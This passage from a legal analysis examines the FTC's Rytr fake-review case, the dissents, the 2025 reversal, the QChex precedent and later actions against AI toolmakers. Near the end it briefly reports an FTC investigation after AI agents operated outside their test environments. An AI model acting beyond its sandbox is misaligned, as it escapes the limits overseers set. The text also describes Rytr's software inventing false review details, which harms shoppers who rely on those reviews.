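The heaviest users are harder for Holyoak to explain. In a footnote, she accepted that several of the FTC's examples of high-volume users involved drafts that "seem likely to have been fake if used". She objected that the complaint alleged no facts showing that any of those drafts had reached consumers. That is a gap in the FTC's evidence, but the test requires only likely injury, and it would be odd for someone to generate tens of thousands of reviews without intending to post any.

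Holyoak put more weight on the benefits, which she said the majority had failed to consider. The complaint described the tool as producing reviews quickly and with little effort, as if this were a fault, but she called it "a feature, not a bug". She argued that some customers might never write a review without help, and that other shoppers would learn from any reviews the tool led them to post. Honest businesses would gain too, because more of their satisfied customers would leave reviews.

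Holyoak argued that even made-up details could be useful, such as the claim in the dog shampoo review that the dog was shedding less. She imagined a customer who reads this draft, realizes that their dog has actually been shedding *more*, and corrects it. Readers then learn about a drawback that would otherwise have been missing from the review.

This clever answer shows that an inaccurate draft can be useful. But the user has to notice the invented detail, remember what really happened and fix the draft. A less careful user would post a false claim about shedding that they would never have thought of themselves. Holyoak offered no evidence about which kind of user was more common, though the FTC had to prove its case.

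### Holyoak on the ban and the use of settlements

Holyoak thought that banning Rytr from offering any review-writing service went too far, even if the company had broken the law. The alleged harm came from users who might misuse the tool, but the ban also took it away from everyone who might use it properly. She feared other AI developers would conclude that they could be liable for a neutral product even if they had deceived nobody.

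She also drew on Swindle's dissent in the Shell case to dispute the deception count. She argued that the FTC had not shown that the drafts were misrepresentations, and if they were, she did not think they were Rytr's, because users chose the tone, whether a review would be favorable, and whether to edit or post it. Users did make those choices, but Rytr's software invented the professional roofer in the roof inspection example, whereas Shell's customers repeated a claim that a person at Shell had written. The older cases don't establish who is responsible for a claim that a machine makes up.

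Holyoak opened her dissent by arguing that the Commission should not use settlements to advance claims that a court would be "highly unlikely to credit". A company may settle a weak case to avoid the cost of fighting it, and the prospect of a settlement can make the agency less careful about its legal theory. Other companies then read the complaint and change their practices, although no judge has approved the theory. A month earlier, in a case against a car dealer, she had similarly criticized the Commission for asserting its new "unfair discrimination" theory only in consent orders.

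Lawyers did treat the Rytr complaint as a signal to other businesses. Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* advised any company that provides services to third parties to study it closely, whether or not the company used AI. The article called the deception count unusual because the FTC normally also alleges that somebody actually deceived consumers. It also questioned how a similar complaint would fare in court, since Rytr settled and no judge had to rule on this one.

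## Where the two sides part, and the reversal of 2025

The dissenters' view of the Rytr case became the Commission's official position on December 22, 2025, when the FTC voted 2-0 to set the consent order aside. By then nobody from the original majority was still in office. Trump had fired Bedoya in March, and Bedoya formally resigned in June, according to the American Economic Liberties Project, the advocacy group where he is now a senior adviser. Holyoak had also left, so the two votes came from Ferguson, now the chairman, and Mark Meador, another Republican.

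### How the Commission reversed itself

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which told the FTC to review its final orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The plan also told the agency to review investigations begun under President Joe Biden, as the law firm Reed Smith noted. The Rytr order was an obvious candidate for review, since the new chairman had already written a dissent arguing that the case was wrong.

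Normally the FTC must tell a company what change it proposes and why, then give it 30 days to respond. Rytr agreed to the cancellation and waived those rights, so the Commission could act at once. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, the FTC had reopened an order on its own initiative only a handful of times in 25 years, and nearly always to modify it.

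The FTC can reopen an order if the facts or the law have changed, or if the public interest requires it. Ferguson and Meador relied on the public interest. They reasoned that the complaint described no violation, so the order protected nobody and any burden it put on innovation was undue. They did not quantify the ban's burden on Rytr or anyone else. The burden on Rytr may have been small, since the company no longer offered the review feature, as Holyoak had noted in September 2024. The dissenters had worried more about the effect on other developers.

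The argument therefore depends on whether Rytr broke the law, and the two commissioners claimed more on that question than they showed. They mostly argued that the complaint contained too few facts to establish a violation. But they also stated flatly that Rytr's services "did not violate Section 5". An inadequate complaint doesn't prove that, and they cited nothing from the FTC's investigation that cleared the company. However, Ferguson had written in 2024 that he had seen no evidence that the feature lacked honest uses, so the investigators may have had little evidence on that point.

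### The three situations

The set-aside order lists three situations in which courts and the Commission have accepted the theory of means and instrumentalities:

- A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use to mislead consumers.
- A supplier provides a product or service that is inherently deceptive.
- A supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to violate Section 5.

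Ferguson and Meador found that Rytr fitted none of them. The FTC had not alleged that Rytr itself created deceptive marketing material. In their view, the review feature was not inherently deceptive, because people could use it honestly. And the FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew or should have known of any deception.

They wrote that there were "at least" three such situations, so there may be others. Still, Reed Smith expects companies to use the list to resist similar charges.

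The list is narrower than Ferguson's own account in 2024, which also covered products whose only purpose is to help someone break Section 5. The set-aside order leaves these out and adds that it is "plainly wrong" to call a product inherently deceptive if it has a legitimate use. That rule would have helped the punch-board makers in *Peerless*, who lost although their boards had lawful uses. Read literally, the new wording could protect a product with a very small legitimate use, unless the FTC can prove what its maker knew.

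### Did the review feature have an honest use?

Ferguson and Meador thought the majority's own complaint undermined its position on this point. They wrote that the complaint "itself acknowledges" honest uses of Rytr's platform, including creating "an editable first draft of a review", and cited paragraph 7.

That paragraph contains no such acknowledgment. In its single sentence, the FTC alleged that the service generates "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly and with little user effort". The surrounding paragraphs don't mention drafts or editing either. Paragraph 4 describes users who select, copy, paste and use the text, paragraph 5 covers prices, and paragraph 6 describes copying the text to post it elsewhere. Holyoak had made a similar mistake in her dissent, citing paragraph 4 for the statement that users could "modify" the text.

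The dissenters reasonably inferred that the review feature produced editable drafts, since anyone who can copy text can also edit it, but the majority did not concede this. The complaint lists other Rytr tools with honest uses, but the case was about the review feature. The set-aside order makes the distinction between that feature and the other tools less clear by referring to the "platform".

Ferguson and Meador also thought the FTC had contradicted its claim of "no or de minimis" legitimate use by describing a tool that helps people write reviews with little effort. The two statements are consistent because a tool can save effort without having a legitimate use, as a machine for printing counterfeit concert tickets does.

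They were right that the FTC had no statistics on honest use, but wrong that it had no "qualitative evidence", because it had the sample reviews. In one, a user entered only the name of a replica Gucci canvas messenger bag, and the software wrote that the bag held eight liters and had a hard shell. In another, a user asked for a review about roof damage repair, and the software praised the contractor for handling the insurance paperwork. Both samples support Consumer Reports' argument about how much an honest customer would have to rewrite.

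In each sample, however, the user typed only a few words. The FTC gave no example of someone who entered several true details, and it didn't report the creativity setting for any sample. A customer who described a real experience and set creativity to "none" might have received something much more usable.

Rytr's records could largely settle the point. The FTC had enough access to count reviews and quote prompts, so it could have drawn a random sample of sessions and compared what people typed with the text Rytr produced. Interviews with ordinary subscribers would show whether they corrected that text before posting it.

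Even then, someone would have to decide whether to count users or reviews. The FTC's figures imply that the 24 heaviest subscribers generated at least 342,000 reviews. Matching that output at one review each would have taken 342,000 honest customers, about 4% of the 8 million users Rytr claimed for its whole service. So most people could have used the feature honestly while most of its output was fake. Neither side explained whether the share of users or the share of reviews should decide the case.

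### What Rytr had reason to know

Ferguson and Meador treated the usage records as the closest the majority came to alleging knowledge. They objected that the majority did not allege that Rytr knew or should have known that subscribers were deceiving people. That description is fair. The complaint does say that Rytr "intended" its service to generate unlimited reviews quickly, but this allegation is about the volume of reviews, not about whether Rytr knew of any deception.

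The records could probably have supported the missing allegation for a few accounts. The best example is the subscriber whose email address matched the name of the business being reviewed. A business might draft a testimonial for a satisfied customer to approve, but it would be unlikely to generate thousands, as this account did. Rytr held the email address and the reviews, so anyone there who looked at the account would have had reason to suspect fraud.

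It is harder to say whether Rytr should have looked. Twenty-four accounts are few enough to check by hand. But the FTC did not allege that Rytr monitored individual accounts or that anyone had complained to the company about fake reviews. As Holyoak pointed out, it also did not allege that Rytr tracked what happened to the text after a user copied it.

The majority never explained why the complaint does not allege knowledge, and the public documents fit two explanations. The majority may have thought the allegation unnecessary. Ferguson himself required proof of knowledge only for products with both lawful and unlawful uses, and the majority believed this feature had almost no lawful ones. Or FTC staff may have had no evidence that anyone at Rytr had read the records.

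The omission is awkward for Bedoya in particular. Seven months earlier he had joined Khan's statement in favor of an impersonation rule that would cover only suppliers who knew or had reason to know of the misuse, and Ferguson cited that proposal against the majority. The two positions can be reconciled, because the impersonation rule would have applied to goods and services of every kind, including many with obvious honest uses, and so needed a knowledge requirement more than a case about one suspicious feature did. But this defense works only if the majority was right that the feature had no real honest use. If it had one, the standard Bedoya supported in February suggests that the FTC should have alleged knowledge in September.

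The best evidence would be internal messages, customer complaints and any reports that listed the heaviest users. A single email from a manager discussing the account with 83,000 moving-company reviews would satisfy even the stricter version of Ferguson's test. If nobody had ever looked at the records, the legal question about unread records would remain.

### What the QChex case adds

The unfairness count depends less on knowledge because of *FTC v. Neovi, Inc.*, a check-fraud case that Consumer Reports cited in the majority's defense. McKeown (2010) wrote the opinion for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Neither dissent discusses the case, nor does the set-aside order.

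From 2000 to 2006, QChex let users draw checks on bank accounts without properly verifying them, and sent the finished checks by email or post. It eventually froze more than 13,750 accounts for fraud, and the victims included the FTC. Those accounts had produced nearly 155,000 checks worth over $402 million, more than half the value of all the checks drawn through the site.

QChex argued that it hadn't created the checks, because nothing could happen without a user's input. McKeown replied that by this logic a publishing house doesn't create books, since it needs an author. Both the company and its users had contributed, and a single violation can have more than one perpetrator. This is a good answer to Holyoak's argument that Rytr's users were responsible for the reviews. But McKeown was applying the unfairness test, and she did not decide whether a company's software can make a misrepresentation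 on the company's behalf, which was Holyoak's point about the deception count.

McKeown held that the FTC Act does not require "actual knowledge of the harm". A company can be liable for contributing to someone else's fraud if the injury was a "predictable consequence" of what it did. She also denied that this was aiding and abetting, because QChex had caused harm through its own conduct. The majority could have used this reasoning to defend the unfairness count without proving what Rytr's managers knew.

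But QChex had received hundreds of letters and thousands of phone calls about unauthorized checks, and its president testified that the company had expected fraud from the start. McKeown relied on this evidence in finding that QChex had reason to believe the fraud was widespread. Her opinion therefore gives less support to a case in which the FTC alleges neither complaints nor warnings.

QChex also took part in the fraud at a later stage, by making the checks and delivering them to the people who would try to cash them. Rytr produced text on a subscriber's screen, and the subscriber still had to post it.

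The remedies also differ. The court ordered QChex to give up $535,358 in revenue but allowed it to create checks again if it followed specified verification procedures. Rytr's ban had no such exception. If QChex could return to business with safeguards after fraud on that scale, it is hard to see why Rytr could not have had a similar option. This objection concerns only the remedy and does not dispute the finding that Rytr broke the law.

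### Was a posted review necessary?

The majority has the stronger legal argument about harm, because the words "likely to cause" in the statute would be pointless if the FTC always had to show that someone had been harmed. In the QChex case, Judge McKeown repeated an earlier court's view that a "significant risk of concrete harm" can be enough. She also upheld the finding of injury even though the lower court could not determine exactly how many checks were fraudulent.

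There were many victims, so she did not have to decide how much evidence of risk would be enough when no victim had been found. In Rytr's case, the FTC had to infer the injury, which would occur only if subscribers posted false reviews, websites published them, and shoppers relied on them.

The volume of reviews makes this inference strong for the heaviest subscribers. Ferguson and Meador asserted that the complaint failed to show even a likelihood of injury, but they didn't discuss these accounts when they applied the unfairness test. The set-aside order is weakest here. Their case is better for subscribers who generated only a few reviews, because the FTC knew almost nothing about what those people did.

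Even if injury is likely, the FTC must also show that benefits don't outweigh it to prove the unfairness count. In the QChex case, the agency submitted a declaration from a law professor saying that large banks offered the same services more cheaply and securely. QChex answered with a short statement from one of its executives, which the court found worthless. The FTC published nothing comparable on Rytr's benefits, and because the case settled, no judge asked for it.

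Investigators could have tested whether harm had occurred by searching review sites for Rytr's text. The records named garage door companies in 13 cities, which would have given investigators a place to start. An exact match from an account with thousands of reviews would have answered the dissenters' most effective criticism. Finding no match would have proved less, since subscribers might have edited the text or websites might have removed it.

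### Criticism of the reversal and the FTC's answer

The Consumer Federation of America, which had supported the original settlement, attacked the reversal the next day. In *CFA Statement on the FTC's Corporate Pardon of Rytr* (2025), Ben Winters, the federation's director of AI and privacy, called the decision "a green light for scammers". He said the decision's message to Americans was that fake reviews were acceptable if a technology company used AI to create them at scale.

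This goes too far. Posting fake reviews remained illegal, and the FTC had said when it announced the reversal that it would keep pursuing those who use AI to break the law. About half an hour after that announcement, by Reed Smith's account, the agency reported sending warning letters to ten companies, which it did not name, over possible violations of its new rule on consumer reviews. DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025) describes the letter template, whose examples included paying employees to obtain five-star reviews from friends and family.

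But Winters had a point about scale, which the letters don't address. A supplier can serve thousands of fake reviewers, and if the FTC leaves the supplier alone, it has to find each reviewer separately. By the time of the reversal, the rule had been in force for 14 months and the FTC had alleged a violation in only one case, against Growth Cave, according to DLA Piper. That case was mainly about false earnings claims.

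Searches have turned up no statement, interview or post by Bedoya about the reversal, so it is unknown whether the dissenters' arguments or the FTC's second look at the case changed his mind.

### How the FTC has treated toolmakers since

The reversal did not start a general retreat from AI cases. DLA Piper thought similar reversals unlikely because Rytr was the only AI case Ferguson had voted against. The set-aside order cites the DoNotPay settlement as an example of proper enforcement.

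Two weeks earlier, Ferguson and Meador had also kept a ban on another seller of easily misused software. On December 8, 2025, the FTC refused to lift its 2021 order against Scott Zuckerman, whose company SpyFone had sold apps for secretly monitoring other people's phones, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Rejects Spyware Company Owner's Attempt to Overturn Ban* (2025). The FTC's complaint had alleged that stalkers and domestic abusers used apps of this type, and one of its charges was that SpyFone had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that buyers used its apps lawfully.

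That charge resembles the case against Rytr, but the FTC gave other reasons for refusing Zuckerman's petition: neither the facts nor the law had changed, he had failed to comply with the order, and his newer businesses collected personal data. SpyFone had also lied about its response to a data breach, and its apps were hidden on the victim's phone. Zuckerman, unlike Rytr, had to persuade a Commission that wanted to keep the order. The decision shows that the same two commissioners would leave a ban on a tool in place, but not that they accepted the theory behind it.

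No 2026 FTC case against an AI toolmaker over its customers' deception has come to light, nor has a court ruling that applies Section 5 to a toolmaker on that basis. The agency has instead turned to what AI companies' own systems do. In October 2026, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR after AI agents had operated outside their test environments. The agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic later that month, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

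Ferguson's comments on those incidents are consistent with his dissent. At a Reuters event on September 25, exactly two years after the Rytr settlement, he said that nobody would ask what to do about a tool that did what someone told it to do. He was objecting to companies that blame their agents for what the companies themselves set in motion. By the same principle, the subscriber who asked Rytr for a fake review would be responsible for it.

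State and local officials have been more willing to pursue suppliers, as Hogan Lovells had predicted. In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney sent cease-and-desist letters to Apple and Google over 13 "nudify" apps in their stores, according to Tate (2026), in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*. These apps turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images. Apple and Google are even further from the misuse than Rytr was, since they only distribute the apps. Florida's attorney general has accused OpenAI of spurring young people to commit crimes and violence, and has asked a court to stop it from developing models without outside guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. A letter or lawsuit does not establish that a supplier is liable, and neither action concerns fake reviews.
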